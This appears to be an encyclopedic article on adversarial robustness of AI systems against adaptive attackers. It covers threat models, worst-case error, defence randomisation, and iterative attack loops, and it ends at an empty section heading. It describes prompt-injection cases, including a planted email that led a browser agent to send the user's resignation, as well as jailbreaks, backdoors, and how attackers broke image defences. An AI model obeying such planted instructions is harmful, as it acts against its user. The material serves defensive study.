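# Adversarial robustness against thinking adversaries

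## What a thinking adversary is

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep doing its job while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in spam filters and image classifiers, and now also study it in chatbots and agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as sending email or using a web browser. The hardest opponent for any of these systems is a thinking adversary, a human or AI attacker who pursues a goal against the system and learns from its responses.

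Suppose an office assistant built on a language model summarises its user's inbox and can also send mail. An attacker without a password can still email the user, so they send a message containing an instruction meant for the assistant. When it fails, the attacker rewords it and tries again. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest based on this situation, with a simulated assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get the assistant to send a message its user had not requested. They never saw its output, but after each attempt they learned which objectives the email had met, and there was no penalty for failing. One email that worked reads like a note from a harried colleague, who says the boss is yelling and offers pizza and beer for the favour.

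An attack success rate (the share of attack goals achieved) means little unless one knows how many attempts each attacker had. In the contest's first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions got all the way through, which makes the defences look strong. They look a good deal weaker when measured by the share of teams that eventually succeeded. On the level where the email had to extract a profit forecast from another message, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, a program that flags attacks by their wording. About 32% beat a second language model acting as judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Across the first phase, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success against the classifier, 159 against a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and 506 against the judge. These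 averages exclude teams that gave up, and the counts vary enormously between teams.

A static attack, such as a list of known malicious emails replayed against each new product, stays the same whatever the defence does. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. The contestants knew which defence guarded each level and could also revise after each failure. Knowledge alone can be enough, since an attacker who has read a good description of a filter may beat it on the first try.

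DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report setting out research challenges for national security, defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and intended performance under "deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, wrote the report with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government centre for AI testing and standards. The agencies drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The announcement of the report, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), gives the aim as AI that is "resilient by design".

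Some of these adversaries will probably be AI systems that send thousands of probes a second. Slower AI attackers already exist inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its own browser agent, with rewards for successful attacks. The attacking model drafts a malicious message. A simulator runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacking model uses to revise the draft. This cycle repeats several times. In one attack the model found, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent came across a malicious email already in the inbox, followed its instructions, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

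### What an attack can damage

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker may violate. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Integrity, the property in DARPA's definition, means that no attacker has manipulated the system's behaviour for their own ends. It differs from accuracy, which measures how often a model makes mistakes of any kind. A model loses its integrity when it makes the one mistake an attacker wants, even if its average score hardly changes.

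A single planted email can violate more than one of these. Sending an unrequested message is a failure of integrity, and if the message contains the profit forecast, it also breaches confidentiality. Attackers can also target availability. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker with access to only 1% of a filter's training messages could make the filter useless, and that a more focused attack could keep a victim from receiving particular emails. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, uses the same three categories under slightly different names. It adds a fourth for generative AI, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on how the system may be used.

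Robustness and resilience are also different properties, though DARPA's report uses the words interchangeably. Robustness means continuing to behave as intended under a stated range of inputs or attacks. Resilience means limiting the damage, keeping essential functions running and recovering when some attacks succeed. An assistant that ignores the planted email is robust to it. If the assistant is fooled by the email but cannot send anything outside the company without the user's approval, the model was not robust, but the system as a whole may be unharmed. DARPA asks for this sort of resilience in groups of cooperating agents, which should still achieve their main objectives when an adversary has subverted some members. One successful attack of the stated kind disproves a claim of complete robustness, whereas a claim of resilience already allows for some attacks succeeding.

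### Threat models

No system withstands every conceivable attacker. Someone who can rewrite a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can make it do almost anything. A defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of which attackers it is meant to stop. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without a threat model is usually either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

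A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities further into access (what the attacker can interact with) and budget (how many tries, how large a change, how much computing). *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also treats computational effort separately. The usual distinction in knowledge is between white-box attackers, who can see the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who see only its outputs, though many real attackers fall somewhere in between.

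Four kinds of attack recur throughout the field. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection plants instructions in material that a model reads, so as to turn it against its user's intent; the office email is a case. Data poisoning inserts material into training data to change how the trained model behaves. Typical threat models for the four look like this:

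| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example (image classifier) | Any wrong label, or one particular wrong label | Often white-box in research | The pixels of the input | A maximum change per pixel; computing time |
| Jailbreak (chatbot) | An answer the model should refuse | Often only the replies; the weights too, if the developer has released them | The attacker's own conversation with the model | Number of queries |
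| Prompt injection (email assistant) | An action the user did not request | In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, how the defences worked | One email in the user's inbox | Number of emails sent |
| Data poisoning (spam filter) | Changed behaviour after training | Perhaps only where the training data come from | Some of the training messages | In the attack by Nelson and colleagues, 1% of them |

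Jailbreaks and prompt injections can use similar wording, and usage of the terms varies. Vassilev and colleagues also apply "prompt injection" to some attacks by users, and call planted injections "indirect". Here, a jailbreak is an attack by the user on the developer's rules, while a prompt injection is an attack on the user, who may never see the text that caused the harm. Planted injections work because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, and nothing firmly marks an email as data only.

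Poisoning requires the attacker to act much earlier. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its pages. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in an image. To use a backdoor, the attacker generally needs access twice, first to plant it during training and later to present the trigger.

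Budgets have caused the most argument. Much of the research on adversarial examples allows the attacker only a small change. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of the distance between them, the attack counts only when D(x, x′) ≤ ε for some small number ε. With one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. Carlini and colleagues concede in reply that the small-change rule is highly limited, but hold that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic rules too. Both points can be true, so the small-change test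 is useful for rejecting defences even though passing it is poor grounds for approval.

A second dispute is whether a defence that only slows an attack makes a system more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that robustness has not increased if an adversarial example takes one second to generate against one defence and ten against another. But the email contest treats the number of failed attempts as a useful measure, and OpenAI says its aim is partly to raise the attacker's costs. The 2018 paper seems right when the slowdown is small. A script could work through 506 emails almost as easily as 89 if nothing limited how fast it sent them. Cost protects a system only when it exceeds what the attack is worth to the attacker or what the attacker can pay.

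Threat models should also specify who moves first, which researchers often leave out. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit to a method before seeing the defence, the defender can collect samples of its output and train on them. An attacker who builds each input from the defender's current model leaves no fixed pattern to collect, because changing the model changes the attacks.

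### What the attacker may know

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The one now known as Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Applied to AI, it means that a defence should hold against an attacker who knows how it works.

AI researchers adopted the principle partly through embarrassment. Nicholas Carlini and a co-author had tested some defences against an attacker who did not know that any defence was there, to show that the defences failed even then. Carlini and colleagues write that the pair regret not making that purpose explicit, and ask researchers not to cite the work to justify assuming such a weak attacker. They recommend white-box tests, arguing that a defence that survives them will also survive attackers who know less. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False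 Sense of Security* sets a lower minimum, under which a credible threat model gives the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query it.

Carlini and colleagues still allow a defender to keep a secret if it can be replaced easily after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A cryptographic key meets both conditions, as does fresh randomness for each input. A single random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

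A secret system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, meets neither condition well. Prompt extraction is an established class of attack. Replacing a leaked prompt does not help much, since the new one has to produce the same product behaviour and will probably share the old one's weaknesses. Developers may still prefer to keep their prompts private, but they cannot count that privacy as part of the defence.

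The email contest had secrets of both kinds. Its organisers explained how the defences worked but withheld the system prompt, which is obscurity in Kerckhoffs's sense, so the contestants were somewhat weaker than the attacker he would have assumed. One of the defences, spotlighting, wraps incoming emails in markers with a random ending and tells the model to obey nothing between them. The random ending works much like a key because it is easy to replace, and contestants who could not see the assistant's output had no easy way to discover it. Even so, 53% of the teams that tried spotlighting on the profit-forecast level got past it. Hiding the markers makes it hard to forge the end of an email, but it doesn't stop the model from following a persuasive sentence inside one.

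### The spam filters of 2004

Research on thinking adversaries predates deep learning. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which each side has costs and gains. The original filter scored a message by combining the evidence from its individual words. The spammer looked for the lowest-cost set of changes that would get a spam message past the filter, and made them only if they cost less than a successful delivery was worth. The improved filter accounted for this strategy by adding up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the spam messages that such a spammer would have changed into that message.

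In a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to twenty innocent words to each message. The improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and instead studied how an attacker might learn enough about a filter to beat it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, however, assuming perfect knowledge is the safe choice. The improved filter also relied on knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy, which is a more doubtful assumption because few defenders can know that much about their attackers.

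Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds. When spammers could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. Spammers filled their messages with words that had looked innocent in the previous round, so the filter learned to count those words as suspicious. The spammers then dropped them, and the words came to look innocent again.

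## Why deliberate attack is worse than random noise

Engineers usually estimate how often a spam filter fails by running it on a sample of mail and counting the mistakes. The resulting average is a fair guide to future performance as long as people write their mail without considering the filter. But spammers, like the one Dalvi and colleagues modelled, choose words for their effect on the filter's score.

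### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a classifier f receives an input x whose correct label is y, and let ℓ equal 1 when the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The ordinary error rate is

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where E stands for the average over the inputs and labels that the classifier meets in normal use. For an attacker who can move each input by a distance of up to ε, the corresponding rate is

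R_ε(f) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where the maximum runs over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε. It equals 1 if even one of those altered inputs gets a wrong answer. A test with random noise has a second average in that place. Suppose that for every photograph in a collection, one in a million of the permitted changes produces a wrong label. The error rate under random noise is then 0.0001%, and the worst-case rate is 100%.

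Ordinary training tries to minimise R(f), which takes no account of an attacker. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, it is therefore unsurprising when R_ε(f) turns out large. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) instead proposes that training should minimise the worst-case rate.

Even R_ε(f) is milder than a true worst case, because it averages over starting points. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines worst-case risk as the highest loss anywhere in the input space, and treats the version with a small ε as a more manageable substitute. The difference matters for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can write the whole message instead of altering someone else's.

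The same formula covers language models that read images, if ℓ measures how wrong the whole written answer is. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that standard models' scores on describing pictures and answering questions about them fell to near zero when attacks changed each pixel by only a few of its 255 brightness steps.

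### Ten thousand small changes

A simple classifier shows why the gap exists. It has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small grey picture, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies every input by its weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For one picture of a cat, the total is 100. Someone then changes each input by 0.02.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input whose weight is +1 and raises every input whose weight is −1. Each change takes 0.02 off the score, so all 10,000 changes take off 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The score drops from 100 to −100, and the model no longer classifies the image as a cat.

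With random signs, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so the average effect is zero. Each change has a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004. Variances of independent changes add, so the total variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The score typically ends up between about 98 and 102. Reaching zero would take a drop of fifty standard deviations, and the chance of that is below one in 10^500 by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms.

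For n inputs and a change of ε to each, the chosen change moves the score by εn and the random one by about ε√n. The ratio is √n, which is 100 here, but it is smaller when the weights are unequal. If wᵢ is the weight of input i, the attacker moves the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, while noise moves it by about ε√(Σwᵢ²), and these are nearly equal when a single weight dominates. The vulnerability is greatest in a classifier that adds up many weak pieces of evidence, which reasonably describes most image classifiers.

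An attacker who can see the score doesn't need to be given the weights. They could change one input at a time and note whether the score rises, and 10,000 such tests would reveal the sign of every weight. Random noise is never adjusted based on earlier results, however long it continues.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this linear argument and used it to design an attack on neural networks. A network has no single list of weights for its inputs, but the gradient of its loss shows whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack increased the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the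 attacked digits.

They also trained a network on noise, randomly adding +ε or −ε to every pixel. It still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong, while a network trained on the attacks got 17.9% wrong. The linear example explains most of this. Random changes nearly cancel out, so a noisy digit is seldom much harder to classify than a clean one, and the network learns little from it.

Neural networks may not behave like the linear example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary input and its attacked version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that there are more bends along the direction of attack than along a random direction. This is strong evidence against the claim that a network is linear around each input. The √n gap may still remain, because it depends on the shape of the boundary between two labels, which can stay nearly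 flat even if the scores on both sides bend a good deal.

### Boundaries that curve

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat the boundary has to be. Let r be the length of the smallest change that alters the label of a given input, and let d be the number of inputs. They then restrict the attacker to m directions picked at random, and ask how large the smallest successful change becomes. For a linear classifier the answer, with high probability, is about

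√(d/m) × r.

Suppose an attacker can change a d-dimensional input only within a random m-dimensional subspace. If m = d, the attacker can choose any direction and needs a perturbation of length only r to change the classifier's output. If m = 1, the perturbation must lie along a single random direction, which models random noise, and the required length is on the order of √d × r.

They proved nearly the same result for other classifiers, provided the boundary does not curve too much. They measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it, so a larger ball means a flatter boundary. When the ball is large enough, the required change is between 0.875 and 1.45 times the linear estimate, apart from the uncertainty already present in the linear case.

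The condition is strict for pure noise. Images in the larger tests by Fawzi and colleagues consist of roughly 150,000 numbers, so with m = 1 the ball's radius would have to be at least 750,000 times r. They did not measure curvature nearly that precisely, though the two-dimensional slices they drew show nearly flat boundaries. Their stronger evidence comes from testing the formula directly on four neural networks, with m ranging from all d directions down to a hundredth of them. On average, the changes needed were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The formula is therefore well supported for attackers with partial freedom. For purely random directions in a real network, it rests more on extrapolation and on one example, in which the noise needed to make a network classify a cauliflower as an artichoke was plainly visible but the deliberately chosen change was not.

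Partial freedom is probably the more useful case, because few real attackers control everything. An attacker limited to 1% of the possible directions needs a change only ten times as large as the smallest possible one, and that may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues changed a classifier's label for one image by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random sizes and positions, and the result looked the same as the original.

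### The reply from ordinary errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, accept this geometry but argue that it does not point to some further defect. Since classifiers make mistakes on noisy images, we should expect to find adversarial examples nearby.

Their calculation starts from the error rate μ that a classifier has when every number in an image receives random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

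−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. Take σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A small colour image of the kind they used has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. One mistake in a hundred at 5.54 therefore implies a mistake more than twenty times closer.

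The networks they tested mostly fitted the flat-boundary prediction. For each image, they found the noise level that gave 1% errors, then used an attack to search for the nearest error, and the distances were close to those predicted. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without any assumption about the boundary. It implies that, for any classifier whose error rate μ on noisy copies of an image is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This result applies only to noisy images, so for clean ones the argument still relies on the boundary being roughly flat.

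Ford and colleagues narrow the contrast between noise and attack. Both produce images in the same region of mistakes, so a defence that pushes that region away from clean images should usually do better against both. This gives researchers an easy way to check a defence, which is to test it in Gaussian noise. Several image defences that others had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, showed no improvement there either. The check can fail, though. One network trained against attacks on handwritten digits became more robust to small chosen changes but not to noise. The connection also doesn't extend to every kind of corruption. Training against attacks cut another network's accuracy under severe contrast changes from about 86% to 55%.

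But the attacker's advantage remains as large as before. Random noise at a distance of 5.54 causes a mistake once in a hundred tries, while an attacker can cause one almost every time at a distance of 0.23. The formula also shows why a good result in noise is weak evidence of safety against attack. Doubling the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.47, would require the error rate in noise to fall from one in a hundred to less than two in a million. A tester who tried a thousand noisy copies of an image and saw no mistakes couldn't tell whether the error rate was that low. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model has to be perfectly robust to average noise before it can be robust in the worst case, so their reply gives reason to take noise seriously but no reason to worry less about attackers.

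### Who moves first

So far the defence has been fixed while the attacker searched for a way past it. Often the defender can choose too, and then it matters who chooses first. Suppose a company can protect its email assistant with defence A or defence B, and attackers can write a malicious email in two ways, a and b. The table gives the share of malicious emails that succeed.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Worst case |
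|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 95% | 95% |
| Defence B | 40% | 30% | 40% |

A company that tests both defences on a fixed collection of type-a emails will find A clearly better and choose it. An attacker who moves second will then switch to b and succeed 95% of the time. B is the better choice against such an attacker because it limits their success rate to 40%. If the attacker had to commit first, the company could use A against a and B against b, so the attacker would choose b and succeed 30% of the time. Moving second therefore raises the attacker's success rate from 30% to 40% when the company chooses its best defence.

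If both sides keep revising their choices, they never settle. The attacker answers A with b, the company answers b with B, the attacker answers B with a, and the company goes back to A. The spam filter of 2004 alternated between two levels of performance for much the same reason. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) finds that, under its assumptions about the attacker, the general contest between a classifier and an attacker has no stable pair of choices when neither side randomises.

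The company can lower the attacker's success rate below 40% by choosing its defence at random for each email. If it chooses A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability (40 − 38p)% and attack b with probability (30 + 65p)%. These are equal when p = 10/103, or about 10%, and the attacker then succeeds about 36% of the time whichever email they send. A is a terrible defence on its own, but using it a tenth of the time helps because it makes attack a less reliable.

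This works only if the attacker cannot see the draw. An attacker who sees it will send b when A is in use and a when B is in use, and will succeed 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 40 = 45.5% of the time. The company would have done better to use B throughout, which would have limited the attacker to 40%.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, the order of moves doesn't matter if both sides can randomise in secret. In the email game, an attacker who has to commit first can also secure about 36%, by sending *a* 63% of the time. In the paper's own example, an attacker can push a point on a line one step left or right. Each of two classifiers errs every time under attack, but choosing between them by coin toss lowers the worst-case error to three quarters, because the attacker has to guess which one is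 in use.

All of this assumes a single attempt. Suppose that a given email either works against a given defence or doesn't, however often the attacker sends it. Against B alone, repeating a failed email is pointless. Against the random mixture, the attacker can keep sending the same type-b email until the company draws A, which takes about ten tries on average. At least 95% of such emails will eventually succeed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The paper tests it on randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. As the attacker resubmitted the same images, the defence's accuracy fell below that of a version with fixed noise.

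Lucas and colleagues also argue, on more mixed evidence, that randomness contributes nothing even against a single attack. One defence they tested adds noise to an image and then cleans the image up with an image generator. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern, but rotating among three fixed patterns also gave 88%. A company could also prevent attackers from benefiting by resending the same email if it computed each random draw from a secret key and the email's text. The same email would then always meet the same defence, though a reworded one would still get a new draw.

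Secret randomness can also make a defence look stronger in testing than it is. Malik and colleagues found that strong random image transformations raised the robustness of unprotected models from near zero to about the level of models trained for it. The attacker in that test had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations, so it had in effect chosen its attack before seeing the defence. Lucas and colleagues recount that an earlier image defence based on random transformations failed once attackers applied the same transformations while building their attacks.

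### Attackers that revise

In the email game, an attacker can, by assumption, find the best reply to a defence. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an AI attacker gains from trying. They wrote 21 scenarios, each with a job for the defending model, a piece of text the attacker controls, and an automatic check for success. In one, the defender recommends whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the reply to the paper's reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, with five battles for every pairing in every scenario, or 945 in total.

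A battle lasts up to fifteen rounds and ends at the first successful attack. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds, but the attacker remembers its own attempts, the defender's replies and the feedback from the check. Since the scenarios and recorded battles stay the same, Jain and colleagues could work out what the results would have been with fewer rounds. The columns show how often each defending model failed.

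| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

If the test had stopped after the first round, the three models would have seemed almost impossible to attack. The size of the increase deserves some caution because Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios partly so that successful attacks would emerge over several rounds. What counts as a success is also a matter of judgement, and a broader definition of a forbidden output raises the fifteen-round total from 108 successes to 152.

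To test whether attackers with fifteen attempts win by learning or just by having more tries, Jain and colleagues reran three scenarios with attackers that got fifteen attempts but could not see what had happened in earlier ones. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 wins, so the advantage depends heavily on how well the attacker uses what it sees. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck.

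The successful attacks were also fairly specific to their targets. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 winning sequences of messages, word for word. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model that had originally lost, and in 12% against the other two models. There were exceptions, such as the sequences built against GPT-5.4, which beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. On the whole, though, a model tested with attacks collected from another model would look safer than it is.

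Like defences A and B, the models had different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini in 3 of 60. In the conference scenario, they won 26 of 60 battles against Gemini and none against Opus. One attack on Gemini succeeded in the twelfth round, when the attacker added forged "corrected" review scores to the end of the authors' reply.

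Memory helped the defender as well. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers succeeded in 57% of battles when the defender had no record of earlier rounds and in 31% when it did. An outsider who can open a new conversation for every attempt, or send each email from a new address, may be able to remove that protection.

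## How adaptive attacks are built, and the defences they have broken

The AI attackers in Jain and colleagues' contests won mainly by studying their own failures. Most adaptive attacks work this way, whether the attacker is a person typing text or a program adjusting pixels. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the common pattern as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the candidates so that the next batch starts from a better point. Because the scores come from the defended system, the loop adapts to the defence even if the attacker doesn't know what it is.

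An attacker usually needs fewer tries when the score shows how far each attempt got. Suppose a planted email has to pass a filter, hold the assistant's attention and produce a payment to the right account, and each rewording has a one in ten chance of succeeding at each stage. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked will need about 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which stages succeeded, and can keep the part that worked while changing the rest, will need about 10 tries per stage, or 30 in total. The parts of a real email can seldom be separated this cleanly, but partial credit usually still helps. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model mark each attempt in their search attacks from 1 to 10.

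A poorly designed score can also mislead the attacker. In one test, an attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which makes a language model more likely to echo it. Those scores revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

### What each kind of attacker needs

With the model's weights in hand, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss and follow it. On images, the standard method repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues many times:

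xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign ∇L(xᵢ, y) ).

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and α the size of a step. If a pixel has changed by more than the permitted amount, Proj moves it back to the limit. A run might take a thousand steps. Simple programs like this have broken image defences far more reliably than people could by hand.

Gradient attacks are harder on text because words can't be changed by small amounts. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) and then tests them. In its original form, it tunes a string of 20 tokens over 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one against only a single defence.

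Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, the attacker gets five attempts at a goal and reads the target's reply and its own score after each. It runs 32 such sessions per goal, and training then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored best. The method does not need the target's weights, but several of their scores depended on the probabilities the target assigned to particular words. An attacker who sees only finished text would need a different score. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train the attacker for its browser agent.

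A search attack improves a pool of past attempts without changing the language model that writes them. The model reads a sample of the attempts, with their scores and the target's replies, and writes new variants. The pool keeps attempts of different lengths and styles in separate groups, so that near-copies of one early success do not crowd out the rest. The attacker only needs to be able to submit text and see the result, although in the tests on filters it also saw the filter's confidence score.

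Human attackers need the least equipment. Those in the same study typed into a web page and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, much more than contestants saw in the email contest. However, the attackers in this study did not know which model they faced or whether any defence was in place.

### Defences that hid the gradient

This kind of loop stalls if the score never changes. Several early image defences stalled attacks this way, and their designers mistook the stalled attacks for evidence that their models were robust.

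Defensive distillation was the most prominent of the broken defences. A network's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities. The defender trains one network with the raw scores divided by a constant T, which spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes, and then trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities. This was meant to make the second network harder to fool, and it cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation.

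The original test was misleading because rounding inside the network removed the gradient that the older attacks relied on. The second network is trained with its scores divided by T but used without the division, so in use its scores are about T times larger. Suppose T is 100 and the right label leads by 5 after the division. In use it leads by 500, and the probability left over for the wrong label is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. The older attacks used this gradient to decide how to change the input, so they left it unchanged.

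The new attacks worked on the raw scores, where the differences are still visible. Carlini and Wagner also tested the distilled network without using its gradient. They built adversarial examples on an ordinary network, pushing each one well past the decision boundary. The distilled network misclassified these examples too, so its mistakes were already there when earlier attacks failed to find them.

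*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed in 2018 that many defences seemed more robust than they were because they obscured the gradients that attacks rely on. A defence can do this unintentionally. Rounding pixel values, for instance, removes the gradient because most tiny changes leave the rounded value the same. Randomness can also interfere with an attack, because the gradient for one random draw may be useless against the next. Testers had run gradient attacks through such components and treated each failure as evidence that the defence worked.

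Athalye and colleagues used two techniques that are now standard. When a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the input through the real defence on the forward pass, then replaces that step with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the step only cleans up an image, the attacker can often treat it as doing nothing on the backward pass. When the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws to find a change to the input that works against most of them.

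### Thirteen defences and their authors' own tests

In 2017 almost nobody tested a new image defence with an attack designed for it. About a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way. They broke all thirteen under the threat models their designers had claimed, and found that most added no robustness.

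Many of the original tests were called adaptive but were not properly adapted to the defence. Researchers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it on their own without asking what needed to change. Others wrote a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. For instance, an attack designed to make a classifier as unsure as possible can achieve that while the correct label still scores slightly higher than the others. More computing power would not have helped, because even a perfect optimiser would have been optimising the wrong loss.

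One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, hid its gradients on purpose, two years after the paper on obfuscated gradients. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that, against losses like this, a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, sometimes does better than one using gradients. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so when the black-box attack does better, testers have an easy sign that the white-box attack was poor.

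Other defences relied on a detector to flag suspicious inputs. An attacker can evade it by choosing an ordinary image of something else and adjusting the adversarial image until the network represents both the same way at the layer the detector checks. That leaves little at that layer for the detector to flag.

The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, and the attacker can ignore the rest. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

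### Twelve defences for language models

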